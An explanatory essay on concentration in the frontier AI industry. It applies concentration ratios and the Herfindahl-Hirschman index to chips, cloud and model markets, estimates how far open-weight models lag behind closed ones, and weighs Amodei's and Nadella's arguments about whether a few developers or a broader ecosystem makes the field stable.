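# Concentration in frontier AI: whether a few companies or a broader ecosystem makes the field more stable

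## Who builds frontier AI and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or close to this level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in its overview *Leading AI companies* that a handful of companies and laboratories build the most powerful systems.

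People disagree about whether having such a small number of developers makes the field more or less stable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned in June 2026 that a few large models could capture most of the value in AI and leave too little for the firms that rely on them. Others think that having few developers makes an agreement on safety possible, because few parties have to consent to it. Both views concern concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold a market, a capability or an input such as computing power. Economists' standard measures of concentration give results for frontier AI that differ by a factor of more than ten.

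### The four layers of the industry

AI reaches users through four layers. Chips carry out the arithmetic. Cloud companies install chips in data centres and rent out time on them. Developers use that computing power to train models and then run them for customers. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Applications are the products people open, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant.

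Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Nvidia's share alone is over 60 percent, according to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Shares also depend on how capacity is measured. Epoch's estimates for mid-2026, reported by the Russian site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), show that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50 percent of peak arithmetic speed worldwide but about 73 percent of the capacity for running AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with a great deal of text in memory. Agents need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as raw speed.

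Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, with Oracle and Alibaba well behind. Younger firms such as CoreWeave, known as "neoclouds", are growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned chips providing 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top model developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026). Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) names Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek as highly ranked Chinese developers. Chinese developers tend to publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. There is no agreed cutoff for what counts as a frontier developer.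 Epoch AI's *AI companies* database has no formal entry criteria. It covers companies whose models are near the frontier or that matter most commercially, but has so far left out Alibaba for lack of data.

Frontier AI developers compete with their own customers in applications. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users. OpenAI's products serve about as many. Independent application firms are far smaller. Perplexity (search), ElevenLabs (synthetic speech) and Cognition (software agents) have each passed $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder.

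Few of the largest firms stay in one layer. Google works in all four. Microsoft runs a cloud and trains its own models. It also held about 27 percent of OpenAI after that company's recapitalisation in October 2025, according to Javaid Sofi in the magazine ProMarket. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies a company whose models compete with its own. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, concludes that competition policy has to examine the whole supply chain, not just count the visible model providers. A firm that already has a cloud and a large customer base can reserve scarce processors for itself and build its model into software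 that people already use.

### The concentration ratio and the HHI

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest few firms. Economists write CR4 for the four largest. According to figures from the research firm Synergy in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026* (2026), Amazon had 28 percent of the world cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft 21, Google 14 and Oracle 4, which gives a CR4 of 67 percent. The ratio does not show how the leaders divide their share. Four firms with 20 percent each have a CR4 of 80 percent, and so do four firms with 35, 25, 10 and 10 percent, although only the second market has a clear leader.

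The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to 0 in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000, or 100², when one firm has everything. The two markets with the same CR4 now come apart, at 1,600 points and 2,050 for their four leaders. For the cloud shares the sum is

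28² + 21² + 14² + 4² = 784 + 441 + 196 + 16 = 1,437

Amazon accounts for more than half of that total. Alibaba, which also had 4 percent, adds 16 points. Three firms with 2 percent and thirteen with 1 percent add another 25, bringing the index to 1,478. Small firms add so little that an analyst can estimate the index closely from the leaders' shares alone. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is about seven for an index of 1,437.

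American competition authorities use the HHI to screen mergers. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points in such a market is presumed illegal, though the companies may rebut that presumption. Five firms of equal size give an HHI of 2,000, which is above the threshold, while six give 1,667. The threshold is a convention, which the authorities raised to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023.

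By the third quarter of 2026, the four cloud shares were 26, 19, 16 and 4 percent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). CR4 had fallen by only two points, to 65, but the four firms' contribution to the HHI fell by 128 points, to 1,309, because the two largest lost share while Google, in third place, gained it. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, with about 3 and 2 percent. These figures cover the whole cloud market. AI-specific services make up around a third of it, by Synergy's estimate in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and a company's share of that third could be quite different from its share of the whole.

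### The answer depends on what is counted

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the HHI to the entire chain of supply, from finished models back to refined minerals, with data as of July 2026. These are the results for models, cloud computing and chipmaking:

| What Akimitsu counted | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | – | about 490 |
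| Use of models on the OpenRouter platform, by provider | 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud services, 2025 | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Frontier models released in 2026 up to July, by nationality of developer | – | 5,539 |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

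Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry, and that the bottlenecks are earlier in the supply chain, in chipmaking and minerals. The evidence is strong for the physical inputs, since one Dutch company makes all the machines in the last row and no substitute exists. The figures for models need more care, because about twenty developers of equal size would produce an index of 490, which is hard to reconcile with the "handful" Epoch describes.

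The low number comes from counting releases. Akimitsu's sample, which draws on Epoch's data, has 164 frontier models for 2025 alone, and they can hardly all have been the best of their time. Each model counts equally, so a developer with five middling models outweighs one whose single model leads every ranking. Suppose twenty developers each release eight models in a year, and three of them make all the top-ranked ones. The index is 500 if it counts all releases, but at least 3,333 if it counts only the top-ranked models. Counting releases is a reasonable way to find out how many organisations can train a large model, but it understates concentration at the top.

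Grouping the same releases by country raises the index, since most of the developers are in two countries. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in 2025 and American ones 68, and those two shares contribute about 4,040 points. The 2026 figure of 5,539 rests on just 23 models, so Akimitsu treats it as provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives that value. If two of the 16 had come from the country with six, the index would be 4,934, which is also far above 1,800. The country index is relevant to how much two governments could control between them, but it is close to irrelevant to companies within one country, which remain rivals.

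The usage data look fragmented for a different reason. They come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many models, so its customers are people who want a choice. The data don't include use through a company's direct contract with OpenAI or a student's use of ChatGPT. Akimitsu calls the data a snapshot from a single platform and warns against reading them as a census. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter activity in July 2026.

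Revenue is much more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at $65 billion a year by the end of July and OpenAI at over $40 billion, in a generative AI market of $175 billion to $200 billion. Every other dedicated model developer was below $1 billion at last report. On these numbers, Anthropic and OpenAI alone contribute roughly 1,460 to 1,900 points to the HHI, a range that includes the official threshold of 1,800. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

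Defining the market more narrowly gives a higher concentration figure. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Information's headline, *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Even if they split that share equally, the index would be at least 3,960. But as Chi-gyu Hwang of DigitalToday points out, the group leaves out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, and a measure of the frontier AI market should include Google.

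The field looks closer when models are ranked by capability. On Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, according to Heffernan. A 39-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. These votes may miss differences on hard tasks, but they show that models can be close in general quality while two companies take most of the money. Arena scores can't be used to calculate an HHI because they aren't shares of a total.

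Computing power is perhaps the best guide to who could train the next frontier model. Epoch AI estimated how much five developers were each using in December 2025, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. If these five are the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220. Business Today quotes an AI Index figure of 17.1 million for the world's stock in early 2026. Measured against that total, the five hold about 36 percent and contribute fewer than 300 points to the HHI. Both calculations are correct, but the second counts everyone who uses AI chips, most of whom are not trying to build a frontier model.

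In its guideline, the U.S. Department of Justice suggests counting the significant competitors when market shares are hard to measure or when a wide gap separates the main competitors from the rest. For frontier AI, the five developers Epoch identifies are a fair start, though people can still disagree about how many Chinese developers to add.

### Three kinds of ecosystem, four kinds of stability

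People who call for a broader ecosystem in AI may want any of three things. One is more frontier developers, say ten companies able to train the best models where there are now about five. Another is wide availability of open-weight models, whose published parameters a university or a small cloud company can run without asking the developer. The third, which is mostly what Nadella means, is that customers can switch models and keep what they have learned. He calls what they keep a "learning loop", meaning a firm's own data, tests and feedback, which improve its AI systems whichever model it uses.

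A field can have many developers, widely available models, or customers who can switch suppliers easily without having the other two. If a single developer published its best model, everyone would have a model to run, but the number of developers would stay the same. Ten closed developers with incompatible products could each lock in their customers. A company with a well-maintained learning loop can switch freely among suppliers even if there are only three. Market data further obscure these differences. OpenRouter's figures attribute the use of an open-weight model to the developer that trained it, although other firms may host the model and the developer can't withdraw it.

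Easier entry or switching in one layer may also leave firms and customers dependent on another. According to Marciniak, open-weight models and rented computing make the market easier to enter, but new firms still need advanced chips and large clouds. Sofi similarly argues that customers who are free to change models may become more closely tied to the cloud that stores their data and tools.

"Stable" is no clearer a word. In this debate it has at least four meanings:

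- Dependable service and prices. A hospital that builds its records system on a model wants that model to work next year, at a cost it can plan for.
- Political acceptance. Voters and governments put up with the way the industry spreads its gains and losses, and do not move to overturn it.
- No dominance by one actor. No company or state gains so large a lead that it can dictate terms to everybody else.
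- No race that sacrifices safety. Developers do not cut testing and safeguards out of fear that caution will cost them the lead, a pattern that critics call a race to the bottom.

A change that helps with one of these can harm another. If a sixth company caught up with the leading five, customers would have another supplier to fall back on and dominance by any single firm would be less likely, but each developer would also have another rival that might refuse to slow down. A merger has the opposite effects. It raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger of developers with 20 and 15 percent of a market would add 600 points, but a safety agreement would need one fewer signatory. An open-weight release protects users against a supplier that raises its prices or retires a model, but the developer can't recall the released model if someone later finds a dangerous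 use for it.

Political acceptance could go either way in all three cases, depending on whether voters are more afraid of large companies or of the technology. Some very important changes would not show up in any index. If every frontier developer agreed to slow its capability gains by the same amount so that safety work could keep up, which the industry calls pacing, market shares could stay the same.

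## Why so few companies reach the frontier, and how fast others follow

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, sixteen developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4 in Arena's public votes. The economists Korinek and Vipra reported both facts in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), but still warned that the market could end up with very few firms, or only one. Their warning is consistent with so many developers overtaking the original GPT-4, because by late 2024 the frontier had moved on and become more expensive to reach. Whether concentration lasts depends on how fast that cost grows relative to the market and how soon cheaper models catch up.

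### A cost that comes before the first sale

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training produces the general model at a large fixed cost, which is the same whether the model serves one customer or a hundred million. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use and adds a smaller fixed cost each time. Inference, or running the model for customers, costs little per request. A firm with more customers can therefore spread the fixed cost over more sales. The firm can also spread that cost over more products, since the same model can correct prose, plan holidays and find errors in software.

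The fixed cost has grown quickly. Empirical patterns called scaling laws predict how much a model will improve with more computing power for training, which makes very large investments easier to justify. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year for fifteen years, and spending on it about threefold. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. If spending kept to the same trend, a 2026 model would cost about $3.8 billion. Such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

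An invented example shows why this limits the number of firms. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on frontier models and running the models takes half of that. Each model costs $10 billion to develop and stays competitive for one year. If the firms are equal in size, the number that can recover their costs is

n ≤ (revenue − running costs) / cost of one model = (60 − 30) / 10 = 3

With a fourth firm, each would have $7.5 billion to cover a cost of $10 billion, and all four would lose money. If the next generation of models costs $30 billion, there is room for one firm if the market stays the same size, or three if it also triples. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or the market will grow faster.

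Price competition reduces the number of firms further. When products are close substitutes, sellers may undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, which economists call Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was near this point. If rivalry cut prices by a quarter in the example and usage stayed the same, revenue would fall to $45 billion, leaving only $15 billion for development, enough for one firm. Online platforms went through a similar process in the early 2000s, when many companies entered quickly and lost money for years before most failed and a few became very profitable. Some AI developers have already dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai.

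The example assumes that sales of the model have to pay for it, which isn't true of every developer. Meta earns its money from advertising and could afford to give its Llama models away. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three on Arena within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. But few companies have enough money to do so. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this spending goes on serving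 customers, but a newcomer still has to compete with these companies for chips and building sites.

Spending on this scale can also collapse. Marciniak compares it with the telecommunications boom, when listed American carriers raised capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. The fibre they laid became part of the later internet. AI chips lose value faster than fibre because better ones soon replace them, so latecomers would probably inherit less from an AI crash. For the same reason, today's leaders can't rely on the chips they already have.

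### Chips, power, data and people

Companies can't always buy chips at short notice, even if they have the money. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for a scarce component barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the component is a small part of that cost. The danger is losing the supply altogether. This favours companies that reserved capacity early, even over a richer firm that arrives later. But supply is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

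Electricity takes longer to arrange than chips. A country may generate enough power but lack the substations and high-voltage lines to deliver it where a developer wants to build. Marciniak reports that some housing developers in west London began learning in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a grid connection, partly because data centres had taken up the capacity. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. A company that can finance its own power supply will meet such a rule much more easily than a start-up.

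Data seems a weaker barrier, because developers increasingly train on synthetic data (text generated by models), which replaces a shortage of data with a need for more computing power. Large technology companies still have private stores of text and video, and the open web is closing to newcomers. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Having more users also brings in more data, but the economist Joshua Gans has shown that this can favour firms that are behind if each extra batch of data adds less than the last.

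Skilled people are scarce because they take years to train, and they prefer to work where the computing power is. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. New firms have to pay a premium to hire staff away from the leaders. But people who leave take what they know with them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

Cloud companies provide several of these inputs together. Microsoft put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by 2024, and for a time was its only cloud supplier. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could use its position to withhold resources from a developer that competes with its own models. So far the investments have done at least as much to create rivals as to hold them back, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have paid for its computing power from early sales.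 OpenAI now has other suppliers, which reduces Microsoft's power over it.

The last cause, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, could outweigh all the others. A developer with the best internal model can use it to write software and run experiments, finish the next model sooner, and then use that one in turn. As long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with each round, and in the extreme case one company ends up with a monopoly. The public record does not show a single leader pulling away. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capability, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which tied. Public scores can't rule the loop out, because companies may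 have better models that they use only internally. Several leaders could also benefit from the loop at once, which would widen their lead over everyone else.

### How followers catch up

The cost of reaching the frontier has risen while the cost of any given level of ability has fallen, so a firm content to be a year behind has a much easier task than one trying to lead. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that output of about GPT-4's quality cost $20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now.

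Distillation makes the follower's task even easier. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model learns from solutions that the leader had to discover through expensive experiments. Someone has to build the stronger model first, so the method is better suited to catching up than to overtaking.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, which makes distillation hard to prevent. In late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Developers complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree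 on whether copyright covers a model's parameters. It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to K3. The newsletter Interconnects credits the model to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design at larger scale. If so, a complete ban on distillation would slow Moonshot down but not erase its progress.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model without paying to train it. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models in July 2026, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. On a standard set of tasks, DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04 per task, compared with $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*,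 the bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90 percent after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

But quick imitation may leave fewer companies at the frontier. In the earlier example, three firms shared $30 billion a year after running costs. If cheap copies arrived after four months and eliminated the leaders' margins for the rest of the year, only $10 billion would remain, enough to pay for one frontier model. Fewer firms could then afford to build the next frontier model, even though users would have more models to choose from.

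Customers have been slower to leave the leaders. Closed providers took 96 percent of model revenue on the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025, before the strongest open-weight releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight. The leaders have begun to charge less. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

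### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure the gap is in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index as the best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

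Other estimates measure the lag differently. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, average it over several months on Epoch AI's index, which avoids the jumps that each release causes. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see or train on. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

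| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, on one day | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
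| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Three to four months is a fair estimate of the lag in general ability. The lag is longer on private benchmarks, which suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 about ten weeks later, and Interconnects judged that the general gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. Barry's figure from October is still at the low end of Amodei's range.

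The gap between open models and the frontier shows no clear trend towards zero, and estimates of past gaps also differ. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, but by Raschka's method R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1, from the year before, was only 71 days behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, nearly ten months, at December 2024. The recent figures all show a lag of months that has neither closed for good nor grown to years.

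The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If closed models improve twice as fast, a follower three months behind is missing twice as much progress. All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

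### What the American chip rule may change

Chinese developers have come this close with much less computing power at home, partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which required no imports. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot loses all access to chips abroad, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

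Raschka's method gives a rough estimate of the effect if Moonshot always came within 64 days of the frontier on release and no other open-weight developer overtook it. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from about two months to eight before each new model, and average about five. With a year between releases, it would reach fourteen months and average about eight. Slower training might also add to the lag by making each release weaker.

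These figures are closer to an upper range than a forecast. The rule allows licensed access, and other developers, including American ones, can publish models in the meantime. Earlier chip restrictions also pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient designs, such as models that activate only the parts relevant to a request. If the rule does prove effective, though, the best open-weight model could soon come from an American company with its own data centres, such as Amazon.

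### Amodei's claim that concentration is structural

In an exchange on X in August 2026, Amodei called AI "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He was replying to people who blame regulation, and he attributed the concentration mainly to the scaling laws. He wrote that open weights help to some extent but shift the concentration towards whoever has the most computing power. He takes that to be roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware suppliers. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

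The first part of the claim holds up for the frontier. High fixed costs and scarce inputs leave room for only a few developers, and imitation may reduce that number. But the scaling laws don't determine who those developers are. OpenAI's 2023 lead disappeared within about a year, xAI joined the leaders as a new company, and Chinese developers are a few months behind with a fraction of America's chips. If computing power translated directly into ability, they would be much further behind. A strong enough feedback loop could still make one company's lead permanent, but the public evidence can't settle whether that will happen.

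The hardware requirements of open-weight models support Amodei's argument, because most people who download the largest models can't run them. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

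His account is too simple, however, because they can rent the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of theirs, so a shift of control to the owners would mostly benefit Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies. Those companies compete to host the same model, as the price difference for DeepSeek shows, and the HHI for cloud services is below the official threshold. A customer who dislikes one host can use the same model at another, but with a closed model this requires the developer's agreement. Control over running a model is therefore less concentrated than control over training the best one, even if some of the same companies are prominent in both.

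This depends on someone continuing to publish good models, and a company that makes its money selling models has little commercial reason to do so. Meta has moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, and Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed. According to RedMonk's analysis, as reported by @IT, firms that earn their money elsewhere have a clearer reason to give models away, since doing so helps Nvidia sell more chips and draws customers to Alibaba's and Google's clouds.

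## Nadella's argument that a frontier without an ecosystem is unstable

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued for much of 2026 that the AI industry can't last if a few model developers keep most of the gains. He made the case in a June 14 essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", posted on X and his personal blog. climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints much of it. He uses "stable" mainly to mean politically acceptable. Microsoft earns far more from cloud computing than from its own AI models, so it can also gain when models are cheap.

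### The argument of the June essay

Earlier software helped people use their skills. Nadella writes that AI models can also continually absorb those skills, from individuals and from whole organisations. Once a model handles storm claims as well as one insurer's best staff, its developer can sell that ability to every other insurer. The first insurer's expertise then becomes a commodity that buyers can get anywhere and choose by price.

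Nadella argues that if the same few models supply expertise to every industry, their developers will collect the money that firms used to earn by knowing their trade. He predicts that "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies and people lost their livelihoods even though national output figures looked healthy. He thinks the consequences are still with us.

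In a November 2025 interview, reported by Albergotti (2025) in *Today's AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0*, Nadella considered a more extreme case. He said that a single model would end the competition between models if it was the most widely used, saw all the data and learned continuously, but he thought this very unlikely. His later argument, from June, applies even without a single winner, as long as a few models take most of the value between them.

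His remedy is for every company to build two kinds of capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people. Token capital is the AI capability that the company builds and owns. The learning loop connects them. Staff use an AI system and correct its mistakes, the company stores what they teach it, and the improved system helps them with the next case. The Indian Express' *Don't let a few models eat everything* explains the three main parts:

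- Private evaluations are a company's own tests, which measure whether a model is getting better at the work the company cares about.
- Private reinforcement learning environments are practice settings in which a model tries the company's real tasks and learns from the scores it gets.
- A knowledge base makes the company's records searchable, so that a model can look up what it needs.

Nadella expects the advantage to compound because each improvement produces better material for the next. He also applies an old software industry principle that a platform does well when other companies create more value on it than its owner captures.

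Later in June, Nadella made the political side of his argument more bluntly in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* carries in full. He said AI leaders can't announce the end of white-collar work, warn that their product might be a weapon, and then ask for all the electricity. He also said the public would not accept a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". He wanted employers to reorganise jobs rather than eliminate them.

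The Journal's reporters also wrote that Microsoft had by then released a set of low-cost models and an agent that lets users choose among models, and was considering hosting a version of China's DeepSeek. In their account, Microsoft lacked a competitive frontier model and had joined the companies trying to turn models into commodities. Nadella objects to the same thing when models do it to other firms' expertise.

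### The switching test at an invented insurer

Nadella offers a test of whether a company controls its AI. The company should be able to replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in the system around it.

Suppose an insurer covers farm buildings against storms. Its private evaluation uses 1,000 old claims whose correct settlements it knows, and the score is the percentage that the AI system gets right. Model A, as supplied by its developer, scores 68. Over a year, the insurer adds a searchable store of policies and builders' prices, 20,000 corrections by its claims staff, and a simulated claims desk where models can train. The system now scores 88, so the insurer's additions have raised the score by 20 points.

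Then the developer of Model A doubles its price, and the insurer moves to Model B, which scores 70 on its own. Because the insurer kept everything in its own files, it can connect them to the new model and reach 87 after some weeks of adjustment. A second insurer did the same work but put it all into a customised version of Model A that runs only on the developer's computers, and kept no copy of the corrections. With Model B it scores 73. The share of expertise that each insurer keeps is

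(new system − new model alone) / (old system − old model alone)

which is 17/20, or 85 percent, for the first insurer and 3/20, or 15 percent, for the second. Nadella restated the test in similar terms on the All-In podcast in September, according to 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*. If a company's evaluation results collapse when it replaces the model, it has become tied to that model.

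The test should subtract the score of the model alone. Suppose that three years later Model C scores 87 with no help and 88 with the first insurer's additions. The insurer would pass a test based on the total, which has not fallen, but its expertise now adds only one point, and any rival that rents Model C gets nearly the same ability. This is the outcome Nadella fears, and it could happen without any leak from the insurer, since the developer could have learned from published court rulings or hired retired claims staff. He writes that companies with an early learning loop will keep their advantage whatever new models can do. That is true only of knowledge that nobody else can get, such as which builders in one county overcharge.

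Switching models takes work even for a company that has prepared. Sofi says that models behave differently and use different formats, so a company may have to test and rebuild parts of its system. On an earnings call reported by Silicon Canals, Nadella advised customers to keep the model separate from the "harness", the software that holds its memory, its context and the actions it can take. A large insurer can pay engineers to do this. PPC Land, a trade publication on marketing technology, notes that Nadella has not explained how a small company without such staff would manage.

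The preparation helps a company bargain over price, and it also helps if the company loses access to a model. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports that companies began to consider a second supplier after the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models. In a similar cutoff, the second insurer would have had to process its claims at 73 percent accuracy until it had rebuilt what it lost.

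### Paying twice, and what the contracts allow

On July 12 Nadella published a second essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", about how expertise gets from a customer to a developer. It builds on a 1962 paper in which the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. In Arrow's case the seller bears the risk. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer bears it instead, because a customer has to reveal what it knows to get useful work out of a model, and so gives up knowledge as well as money.

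The second payment, in his account, is mostly "exhaust", meaning the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and above all the corrections they make. Each one reveals a little of how an expert thinks. The seller keeps learning about the customer, who learns almost nothing about what the seller has learned. Nadella wants a boundary around each company's data, tests and adapted models that nothing crosses without consent. He also wants companies to have the right to train their own models on the answers they pay for.

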